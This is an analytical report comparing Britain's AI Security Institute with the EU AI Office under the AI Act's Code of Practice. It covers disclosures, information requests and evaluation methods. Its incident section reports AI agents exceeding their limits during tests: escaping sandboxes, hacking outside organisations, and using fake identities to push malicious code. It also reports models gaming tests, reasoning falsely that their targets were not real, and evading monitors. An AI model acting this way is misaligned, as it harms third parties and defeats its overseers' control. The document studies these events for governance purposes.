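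Good behaviour is much easier to fake. A model that refuses to attack an outside target may be reliable, or it may have detected that it was being tested. Good behaviour in one pre-release test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave after release, and it becomes weaker as models get better at recognising tests.

Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. After Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during an AISI test in July 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often used bad arguments to conclude that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to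 believe it is in a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly believes this can do real damage.

AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5 in these tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the dispute as being over whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested. An improvement due to training should carry over to ordinary use, but one due to awareness could disappear after release, when there are fewer signs of a test.

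## What the EU code has produced

AISI publishes many of its test results. Under the Code, developers write most of the documents and send them to the AI Office, which keeps them confidential. Some of the work takes place in meetings that have no public record.

| Output | Who produces it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Signatory | A summary, where the Code requires one |
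| Model Report | Signatory | A summary, where the Code requires one |
| Summary of training content | Every GPAI developer, under the Act | All of it, if the developer has published it |
| Technical compliance dialogues | AI Office and developers | That they take place, and their general purpose |
| Requests for information | AI Office | Their existence and main subjects |
| Reports on how to apply the rules | European Commission | All of them |

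Signatories have released many advanced models since August 2025, so the AI Office should by now hold a good number of Model Reports. There appears to be no public total.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many developers have given only sketchy information, or none at all, for the summary of training content.

### What OpenAI added to its earlier rules

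OpenAI has had its own rules for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, since 2023. In May 2026 it published a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the company maintains under the Code. It is also OpenAI's compliance document under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, so the Code was not the only reason to write it.

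When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the new text applied the relevant parts to specific legal duties. That description fits the sections on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. Each has three capability tiers, and the upper two largely repeat the older framework's definitions of "high" and "critical" capability.

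The new document adds more on harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework covered persuasion, but the 2025 version left it to other company policies. The new document covers the subject again and includes influence operations and election interference in its definition, but it sets no tiers for this risk. OpenAI writes that it is "still in the early stages of developing an approach" and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. In the public summary, OpenAI commits to more research on this risk but provides little that an outsider could check.

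OpenAI sets out three tiers for loss of control. A model at the second tier can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. A model at the third outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. The tiers add to the 2025 Preparedness Framework, which treated several related abilities as research topics and set no levels for them. However, OpenAI calls most of the new tiers exploratory and doesn't state in the document which tier its current models have reached.

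The other additions are mostly about legal responsibility. OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU and makes that company's board responsible for overseeing the risks. It promises to publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days. It also promises to review the framework every year, to write a plan to correct any failure to follow the Code, and to decide every six months whether the Model Reports on its most capable models need updating. The AI Office can hold OpenAI to these promises more easily than to general statements about safety.

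The public summary also leaves out some things that the Code requires in the full Framework. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template by the American evaluator METR, describes the safeguards needed at each tier. OpenAI's summary describes its safeguards in general terms without linking them to tiers, and does not estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, although the Code requires independent evaluation unless an exception applies. The confidential version may be more specific on all three points. From the summary alone, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI has fallen short of the Code or has only published less than it gave the AI Office.

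OpenAI gave a broader account of its compliance on 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) lists the company's system cards, its network of outside testers, its two frameworks and its work with CAISI and AISI. Much of this began before the Code existed. OpenAI does not state how many Model Reports it has sent or whether the AI Office asked for changes, and it does not mention copyright, which has its own chapter in the Code. The account shows that OpenAI has an organised compliance effort, but not what the Code changed.

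### The requests of 24 August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI developers, writes that the request, titled "Simple request for information", was less simple than its title suggested. He took it as a sign that the Office now expected developers to have their documents ready and to have signed the Code or found another way to comply.

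Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the contents to Euractiv two days later. The safety questions covered four main subjects:

- how developers protect their models, both online and physically, against theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

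The AI Office separately asked some developers how they comply with EU copyright rules. These developers had not published the required form on their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

Accounts differ on how many companies received requests. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions and that an unspecified number of developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on a Spanish technology blog, gives a figure of more than 30 for safety and copyright together. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) gives the total as "dozens". Mätzler describes one request to GPAI developers, with additional questions for those with systemic-risk models.

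Euractiv's version is probably the most reliable because it rests on an interview with the commissioner in charge. It also explains the other versions, since a writer who combined the two sets of questions would get a single total of more than 30 or "dozens". That total doesn't mean that the AI Office questioned 30 companies about dangerous capabilities, because far fewer companies make models at that level.

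Virkkunen did not name the recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the subjects of EU inquiries after their agents hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, adds that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The topics Virkkunen listed in October closely match those she gave in August, so OpenAI and Anthropic were probably among the first recipients.

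The requests were not accusations, and a developer that received none was not necessarily compliant. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every developer because it had already been in close contact with some of them, so a company could have avoided a formal request by answering the same questions in private. The copyright requests are better evidence of poor compliance, since the AI Office chose those recipients for missing documents or unanswered questions. But nobody can calculate a rate from "more than 30" without knowing how many developers the office had checked.

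### No public evaluation, order or fine

By early December 2026, there was no public record that the Commission had evaluated a model under Article 92, ordered a corrective measure or fined a developer of general-purpose AI. The Commission could have begun an evaluation without announcing it, but a fine would be hard to keep secret.

The Commission's public statements were tougher than its recorded actions. On 11 September its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. More than two months later, the Commission was still gathering information and had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

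In November a group of civil-society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament sent EU leaders an open letter. According to Uuk's summary, it calls for the Commission to follow its own requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The signatories also want the EU to be able to verify what developers report about their computing power and test results. Verification is more urgent than a quick fine, because without it a developer with poor safeguards and a well-written reply may look better than a careful one that admits to problems.

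Because there have been no fines, any effect of the Code so far must have come from the duties themselves, the dialogues, the requests or the threat of penalties. The lack of fines after only four months does not show that enforcement has failed.

### What the German study measured

The clearest numerical comparison of signatories with other developers comes from Germany. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) at Bundesdruckerei, a German printing and identity-technology company, tested 39 models for possible use in German public administration. Their evaluation included scores for how much developers had disclosed about each model.

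The scoring used 21 questions. Twenty came from the Code's model documentation form and covered topics such as architecture, training data and energy use. The last asked whether the developer had signed the Code. Each answer earned up to two points, for a maximum of 42. The researchers used only public information from developers' websites, model cards and technical papers.

Models from signatories averaged 27.6 points and the others 26.3. Signing the Code earned a developer two points, which is more than the whole difference. Without those points, the signatories' average is

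27.6 − 2 = 25.6

and they fall 0.7 points behind the other group. The study therefore provides no evidence that signatories disclose more overall.

The results by subject show where the groups differed. The percentages are shares of the available points.

| Subject | Points available | Signatories | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 6 | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Distribution and access | 6 | 76.8% | 84.9% |
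| Architecture and properties | 6 | 93.5% | 100% |
| Training and data | 8 | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Computing and energy | 6 | 5.6% | 16.7% |

Dalerci and colleagues attribute the signatories' small lead almost entirely to their score on use and deployment. But that advantage is worth only about one point, half of what the signature is worth.

They also explain why even this advantage may have nothing to do with the Code. All 18 signatory models came from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which sell access to models through an API. Such companies need a policy on how customers may use their models, whether or not they have signed the Code. The other group contained more open-weight models from research labs and from small teams that adapt existing models. Anyone who publishes a model's weights must explain how to obtain and run it, and its architecture is usually open to inspection. Each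 group therefore scored well on the information that its kind of product requires.

The two groups also overlap. The study includes open-weight models from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as two closed models from OpenAI. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, came out before the Code, and their developers have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. All the signatory models came from four companies, so one company's practices could shift the average considerably.

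Apertus 70B, from the research project Swiss AI, received the highest score in the study, 38 points. Its developers had designed it to comply with the AI Act, but they were not among the Code signatories in the study. If the Act encouraged them to disclose more, it raised the average of the non-signatories, the group meant to show what happens without the Code. Comparing signatories with non-signatories can therefore miss an effect of EU law on both groups.

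A better test would follow the same developers over time and compare similar products from before and after they signed. A possible starting point is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, in which Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) matched passages from more than a dozen companies' public documents to each measure in the draft safety and security chapter. They did this before the duties applied and stated that they were not judging legal compliance. There seems to be no public audit from 2026 that checks companies' new frameworks against the final Code. Anyone who attempted one would have to work mainly from summaries.

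### Companies still choose their own standards

Even a complete set of documents would not settle whether a developer's tests were good enough. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Under the Code, they are expected to justify some of these decisions, but they have a lot of room to decide what justification is adequate.

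One of Martino Lena's examples is a test of GPT-6 Astra's dangerous capabilities. When the model refused a task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This choice avoids underestimating the model, at the risk of overestimating it. Martino Lena accepts that the choice is defensible but objects that nothing marks it as a judgment about which error is worse, so a reader may take it for a purely technical rule.

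In a more serious case, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released the model anyway. It relied mainly on the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its developer intends) and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. More testing could measure the loss, but someone would still have to decide how much was acceptable, and under the Code the developer makes that decision first.

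The *Frontier Governance Framework* supports her argument. In it, OpenAI writes that deciding whether a model has reached a tier involves "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". That may be sensible, since a single score can mislead, but it makes the decision hard for outsiders to predict or challenge. Still, developers are not entirely free to choose when to stop testing. The Code sets a minimum of 20 business days for most tests, and OpenAI treats a one-off test result as a lower limit on what a model may be able to do.

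Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's development where such judgments arise. Developers would have to record their choice at each point and the principle behind it. The Office could then compare companies without requiring them all to make the same choice. This seems a practical improvement, though it would give a small staff more documents to read, and a company could still describe a weak choice persuasively.

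The Commission has so far responded by clarifying parts of the Code as it goes along. In July 2026 it held a workshop with evaluation experts from 19 organisations on who should count as a qualified, independent outside tester. It published the results in October as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their expertise and their financial and managerial independence from the developer. Once in use, the system should make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly but poorly qualified tester and call the result independent. But the report gives only the Office's current views, which may change, and a well-qualified evaluator may still have to judge a model against limits that the developer chose.

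The European Commission prefers technical dialogues to its formal powers, and these dialogues may address this remaining problem. An official can ask a company why a test stopped when it did, or why it considers a certain level of risk acceptable. Dialogues suit such questions when they have no standard answer yet. But other developers don't see the answers, so they cannot learn from them, and researchers cannot tell whether the AI Office applied the same standard to two companies.

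### Why AISI's output looks larger

If AISI finds that a model can break into a simulated network, it can publish the result under its own name, whereas a similar finding in a developer's Model Report may never become public, or may appear in a system card that does not mention the Code. OpenAI writes that it publishes details of its risk assessments in system cards, so some of the information prepared for the AI Office probably becomes public. Readers cannot tell which parts, or whether OpenAI would have published them without the Code.

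If the AI Office told a developer that its biological tests were too short, the developer might repeat them, find a flaw in its safeguards and fix it before release. The Code would then have made the model safer, but the public record might contain only a product launch and a slightly longer system card, so counting publications would not capture the improvement.

Developers also have a reason to credit AISI publicly for its private work, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, because the cooperation reflects well on them. They have less reason to announce that a regulator made them correct something, since that comes close to admitting they had not been complying. Even if AISI and the AI Office prompted the same number of fixes, outsiders would probably hear about more of AISI's.

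The confidentiality could equally hide a lack of results. The AI Office may have received many Model Reports and questioned few of them. It could make this easier to judge by publishing how many reports it has received, how many it has questioned and how many developers changed their safeguards afterwards. None of those totals would reveal a commercial secret or help an attacker.

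## How each responded to the AI agent incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had acted against outside people or organisations during tests. British and European officials faced these incidents within a few weeks, which makes their responses easier to compare than most of their work. But one incident happened in AISI's own research environment, so British officials, unlike European ones, were responding partly to an incident at their own institute.

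### The incidents

OpenAI's case became public first. In July an agent running on two of the company's models got out of its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Soares, OpenAI called this an unprecedented security incident. In a later technical report, the company found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, as Andrš notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026).

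Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that in each one a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. The same partner had built all four tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

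The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it in its first search, which covered about 141,000 test transcripts. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge, in which seven models had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only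 narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

| Who ran the test | Date of incident | How the agent reached the internet | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | It got out of its testing environment | July |
| Anthropic | January, for the fourth case | A configuration error connected it | 30 July, for the first three cases |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July | AISI had deliberately allowed access | 4 August |

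Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5 (21% of AISI's 43 runs of that model), and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3% of 35 runs). AISI saw no such behaviour in 44 runs of the other five models. Mythos 5 clearly behaved worst, but 21% is an unreliable estimate of how often it would do this, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

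### AISI's response in the first week

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Within about an hour, the institute had ended all the runs, isolated the machines and begun a full investigation. It also cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. The response was fast once the alert came, but the agents had started misbehaving up to three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

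AISI published its account and a 35-page technical report a week later, after warning GitHub, the software platform the agents had used, and contacting other people affected. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, highlights the report's five possible contributing factors, several of which were AISI's own decisions. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and given the agents internet access without telling them what they must not do there.

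In some runs, AISI had also set the task up wrongly, making it seem that the agent could succeed only by exceeding the intended limits. This error explains at most part of the behaviour, since some agents also exceeded those limits when given correct instructions.

AISI's most serious admission is that it accepted the risk of giving agents internet access when models were weaker and did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved. It had some warning. Its blog's list of posts shows that on 21 July, a week before the alert, it reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability tests. In March it had released a benchmark for measuring whether agents can escape from a sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted software. The agents in July did not need to escape because AISI had given them internet access.

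The disclosure drew wide attention, and Scientific American covered it within days. Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new models. This is hard to believe in AISI's case, because the institute had to stop its tests and publish a list of its own mistakes.

### The pause and the restart

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes before it would resume them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it had made all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre:

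- **Internet access.** Staff must now justify giving agents internet access, and finer controls limit what the agents can reach.
- **Monitoring.** New systems watch a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its limits.
- **Test design.** Staff plan for the possibility that a model will exceed its instructions, and check that it can solve the task in the intended way.

AISI resumed most of its evaluation work that week, about nine weeks after the alert. It described the changes as a first phase. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

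The pause covered all of September, when OpenAI and Anthropic launched several of their strongest models. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. In a simulated exercise, AISI looked for the kind of attack Mythos 5 had attempted in July, so it had probably turned its own incident into a test within about five weeks. However, AISI did not publish Astra's results on its hardest cyber range until December, and the pause may have contributed to the delay.

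The controls on access and monitoring should reduce the danger even if nobody works out why the models misbehaved. AISI studied that question separately and published its findings on 23 October. Järviniemi and colleagues found that faulty reasoning about who was real was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but saw similar results in models from other developers. They warn that such reasoning could make models harder to monitor, because a person or program reading it may accept a false justification. AISI added that the problem matters beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

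### AISI as investigator and source

AISI designed the test, ran it, found the incident, investigated it and decided what to publish. An organisation in that position has a reason to blame the model more than its own setup. The October study focuses on the model, although Järviniemi and colleagues say they were examining alignment, which they describe as only one way to prevent such behaviour.

There are some checks on AISI's account. Anthropic analysed the same runs and published its own assessment on the same day. Anthropic had an incentive to find mistakes by AISI, since they would make its model look less dangerous, but it gave the same figure of nine runs out of 43. AISI's August account also includes a lot that embarrasses the institute, which makes a cover-up less likely. AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident, though the two were still working out the scope.

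Ministers and Parliament can question AISI, but Britain has no AI regulator that could investigate how AISI runs its tests. The AI Act might not fill this gap for a similar laboratory in the EU, because its duties for general-purpose AI models fall on the companies that provide them, not on outside testers.

### OpenAI's notice and the complaint from Brussels

The duties to report serious incidents already applied in July, although the AI Office could not yet impose fines. If the Act covers the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI probably had to send the Office an initial report within five days of learning of its models' role, the Code's deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach.

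There appears to be no public copy of an incident notice from OpenAI, or any reliable date for one. By 30 July the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, had complained to Soares that "Europe's response to it has been silence". The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported on 13 August that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, had objected that the EU learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. He also called for the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

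OpenAI's public statement came before the complaints, but the notice is undated. The notice and Benifei's complaint do not necessarily conflict. OpenAI could have published its statement first and notified the AI Office a few days later, still within the deadline. Benifei would then be right, and OpenAI would have followed the Code. The two would conflict only if OpenAI had told the AI Office before the public. Even then, Benifei might not have known, because incident reports go to the Office in confidence, not to members of Parliament.

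Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, and the company discovered it in August. Under a deadline that runs from the day of discovery, a report sent seven months after the event could still have been on time.

The Code's reporting categories depend on actual damage, such as a death or a serious security breach. An attack that fails because one alert person rejects it, as in AISI's incident, may not fit any of them, even if it reveals as much about the model as a successful one. The developer might then have no duty to report it separately, and the AI Office would have to learn about it from the tester's blog.

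### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its formal requests after finding the voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, according to the Euronews report that Constantin summarises in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The Next Web, which published her article, had not verified this independently. But dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a German news agency report from 9 October, also names both companies and links the requests to the attacks.

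On the same day, Virkkunen publicly told the AI Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She did not name either company. One subject of the requests was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. That question fits the OpenAI incident closely but fits Anthropic's less well, because Anthropic's models did not have to break out of anything.

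If these requests were part of the August batch, the AI Office sent them 25 days after Anthropic's first disclosure. If it sent them only in October, when news of them came out, more than two months had passed since that disclosure. It sent both companies follow-up questions in November, which suggests that the first answers did not settle the matter.

### Whether the Act covers models that are still in testing

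The AI Office's questions have started a legal dispute, because some of the models involved were not on sale. Luca Bertuzzi, who wrote the Euronews report, called the cases the first test of the Act's limits.

Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act does not cover testing because of its research exemption. They have a good case, since the definition of a GPAI model seems clearly to exclude a research model that never leaves OpenAI. There is also a practical argument for the exemption, since without it regulators might have to supervise thousands of experiments on models that nobody will ever sell.

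Andrš disagrees, arguing that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because it stays in-house. The Commission's guidelines partly support her, since they apply the Act to internal use that is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects people's rights there. She thinks the question is especially important because companies increasingly use AI to develop more AI. A model that does much of the work of developing a chatbot could be essential to that product even if no customer ever uses the model directly.

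But someone would have to show that the particular model met this test. A research model might contribute little to anything that OpenAI sells in Europe. A break-in could affect people's rights, but lawyers could argue over whether an accidental attack counts as a use of the model. The guidelines are also only the Commission's reading of the law, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject it.

The stage each model had reached matters a great deal here:

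| Model | Status at the time | Case for applying the Act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model | Internal use only | Weakest, unless its internal use was essential to a product or affected people's rights |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | In development | Disputed for the incident itself, stronger once the finished model was on sale |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's tests | Already with selected partners | Strongest, if any of that supply was in the EU |

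The exemption may matter less than it seems for a model that the company later releases. A break-in during testing clearly bears on systemic risk, so it belongs in a signatory's Model Report, and the AI Office should learn of it when the company releases the model. If the company never releases the model, there will be no Model Report to inform the AI Office.

The AI Office can probably also ask about containment without first proving that the Act covers unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic both have systemic-risk models on the EU market and must keep them secure. Officials can ask how they do this, and the answers are likely to cover systems the companies also use for unreleased models. A fine for the Hugging Face break-in would be much harder to defend. The Commission would have to prove that the Act covered the research model, and OpenAI could point out that the break-in happened before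 the power to fine took effect.

The exemption leaves a gap in policy even if it is legally sound. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, observed that risks were now emerging earlier, "during AI development itself". AISI usually tests a nearly finished model before its launch, which is too late to catch an agent that breaks out months earlier. AISI proposed to work with developers on better technical practices, but said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

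### Comparing the responses

| | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Contained its own incident about an hour after the alert and disclosed it within a week | Sent its first formal requests on 24 August |
| Technical detail | A 35-page report and a later study of the model's behaviour | No published findings |
| Publicity | Named the models and described its own mistakes | Confirmed the subjects of its requests but did not name the companies |
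| Power to demand answers | None | Can demand information and fine companies for misleading replies |

AISI looks far better on the first three points, but much of its advantage comes from having run the test itself. It had the transcripts, controlled the machines and could stop the agents immediately. The AI Office was dealing with events inside private American companies, and for the first few days it had no enforcement powers.

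The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents allow a fairer comparison, because neither body had caused them. By late October, AISI's blog listed no investigation of either company's incident. AISI may have advised the companies privately, but on the public record the AI Office did more, because it at least sent formal questions.

AISI's openness has still been more useful to others who test AI models, because they can read how its precautions failed and check their own for the same faults. They cannot do this with OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to the AI Office, which are confidential, although the Office could publish general findings about containment without naming a company.

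The AI Office's legal power mattered most when the companies' voluntary documents proved insufficient, because the Office could follow up with a formal request backed by the threat of a fine. AISI could only have asked again, and in early October the White House request was still interrupting its early access to new models.

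## Why the effect of either regime cannot be isolated

OpenAI might repair a flaw after a test by AISI, or write a longer safety document after August 2025. Crediting Britain with the repair or the EU with the longer document requires knowing what OpenAI would have done if AISI had not tested the model or the AI Act had not applied. Nobody can observe that directly. Researchers who study other laws estimate it from companies, places or periods that the law did not reach, but there are hardly any of these for the most advanced AI models.

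### The effect in symbols

Let Y be some measure of how safe a company's models are, such as the share of serious flaws it fixes before release. Its value at time *t* is

Y(*u*, *e*, *t*)

where *u* is 1 if AISI tests the company's models and 0 if it does not, and *e* is 1 if the EU duties apply and 0 if they do not. For a company that deals with both, the effect of UK testing is

Y(1, 1, *t*) − Y(0, 1, *t*)

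and the effect of the EU duties is

Y(1, 1, *t*) − Y(1, 0, *t*)

Each formula subtracts a hypothetical outcome from the actual one. A researcher has to substitute an observed outcome for the hypothetical one, such as the outcome at a similar company without AISI testing, or at the same company before the EU duties began.

For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the available observations look like this:

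| | EU duties did not apply | EU duties applied |
|---|---|---|
| **No AISI testing** | Before November 2023 | A few models in September 2026 |
| **AISI testing** | From the start of testing to August 2025 | Nearly everything since August 2025 |

All three companies give AISI early access, have signed the Code and sell models in the EU. AISI may not have tested some of their minor models, which would belong in the top right cell, but there is no public list of what it has tested. The table also simplifies by treating *u* and *e* as either on or off, when AISI's access varies between models and the EU duties applied for a year before the AI Office could fine anyone.

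Comparing outcomes in Britain and the EU cannot isolate the effect of either regime, because a company that releases one model worldwide normally gives it one set of safeguards. This rules out the method economists often use to study a minimum wage, which is to compare towns on either side of a border. If OpenAI strengthens a safeguard to satisfy the AI Office, people in Britain get the stronger version too, and a repair that follows a report from AISI also protects people in the EU. Safeguards could differ in particular cases, since companies sometimes launch a product later in Europe, but there is no public sign that a leading company keeps weaker protection against requests about weapons or hacking in Britain than in the EU.

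### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that companies' new models contain 100 serious flaws in each of two periods. In the first period, only UK testing exists, and the companies fix 60 of the flaws before release. In the second, the EU duties also apply, and the companies fix 80.

The increase can have three parts:

20 = E + T + I

E is what the EU duties would add by themselves. T is the general trend, which includes better testing methods, larger safety teams and pressure from customers. I is the interaction, the extra fixes that happen only because UK testing and EU duties exist together. Many combinations add up to 20, including these:

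| Explanation | E | T | I | Fixes in the second period without the EU duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties did everything | 20 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| The trend did everything | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| A mixture | 5 | 5 | 10 | 65 |

All three explanations fit the data perfectly, but they have different consequences for policy. If the EU repealed its duties, companies would fix 20 fewer flaws if the first explanation is right, and the same number if the trend is the explanation. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. With 10,000 flaws instead of 100, a researcher would know the two rates more precisely but would still have one equation with three unknowns.

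The two regimes quite likely interact in practice. The Code requires outside evaluation, and AISI could be the evaluator. A company may also respond faster to a flaw that AISI reports if it has to describe its safeguards to the AI Office a month later. In the mixture, the EU duties add 15 fixes where AISI is testing and only 5 where it is not. Ten of those 15 fixes need both regimes, so dividing them between the two would be arbitrary.

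We cannot determine the effect of UK testing under any of the three explanations, because AISI was testing in both periods. The first 60 fixes include those companies would have made anyway and those AISI added. The split could be 50 and 10, 10 and 50, or 60 and none, and what happened after the EU duties began doesn't help determine which is right.

A company with UK testing but no EU duties in either period would be a very useful comparison, but no known developer fits that description, and a company that builds a leading model has a strong reason to sell it in the EU. If such a company's fixes rose from 60 to 70 over the same period, the trend would account for 10 of the 20, and the EU duties and the interaction would together account for the rest. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that the two companies would otherwise have improved at the same pace.

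The real data are also much worse than the invented data. Nobody knows how many serious flaws a model has, because testers can count only the ones they find, and companies do not publish full counts of those. A rise in reported flaws could mean that models have become less safe or that testers have become better at finding flaws.

### Where the published safety frameworks came from

The documents in which companies explain how they manage severe risks are a real example of the same problem. They are public and dated, so they should be easier to trace to a cause than private repairs.

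Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*. AISI did not exist yet. OpenAI had its first Preparedness Framework by the end of that year.

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI laws and policies, lists their promises to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and, in the extreme, not develop or release a model if they could not. The UK government expected leading developers to publish frameworks "unless they have already done so", acknowledging that some had published them without being asked.

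The Code required signatories to have a Framework, and California then passed its own law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Act requires large developers to publish a framework, assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports. The following table combines these events with the framework dates in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

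| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI publishes version 2 of its framework |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic publishes version 2.2 |
| 10 July 2025 | The Code comes out |
| 14 July 2025 | Meta publishes version 1.1 |
| 2 August 2025 | The EU duties begin to apply |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI publishes its framework |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind publishes version 3 |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
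| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

Timing alone does not show that the EU prompted three companies to act between July and September. One of them, Meta, acted in the same month that it refused to sign the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic revised their frameworks before the Code was final, though drafts of it were already public. California's legislature had been considering SB 53 since January, and all five companies had promised a framework at Seoul. Each event in the table could have affected later documents, and an event that companies could foresee could also have affected earlier ones.

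Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic said it had written a Frontier Compliance Framework to serve "for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", and that much of its content came from practices the company had followed for years. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Comparing the two does not show what SB 53 added, because the compliance framework responds to several laws at once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* presents the same difficulty, since the company wrote it for both the Code and SB 53.

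Companies also influenced regulators. The European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as setting out "concrete state-of-the-art practices", and before the duties applied, Stelling and colleagues could already match many companies' documents to its draft measures. A company that meets such a measure today may be continuing what it did before. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws mainly on the Code and then on existing company policies and SB 53. A company that copied a sentence from the template might not know which of these three sources it came from.

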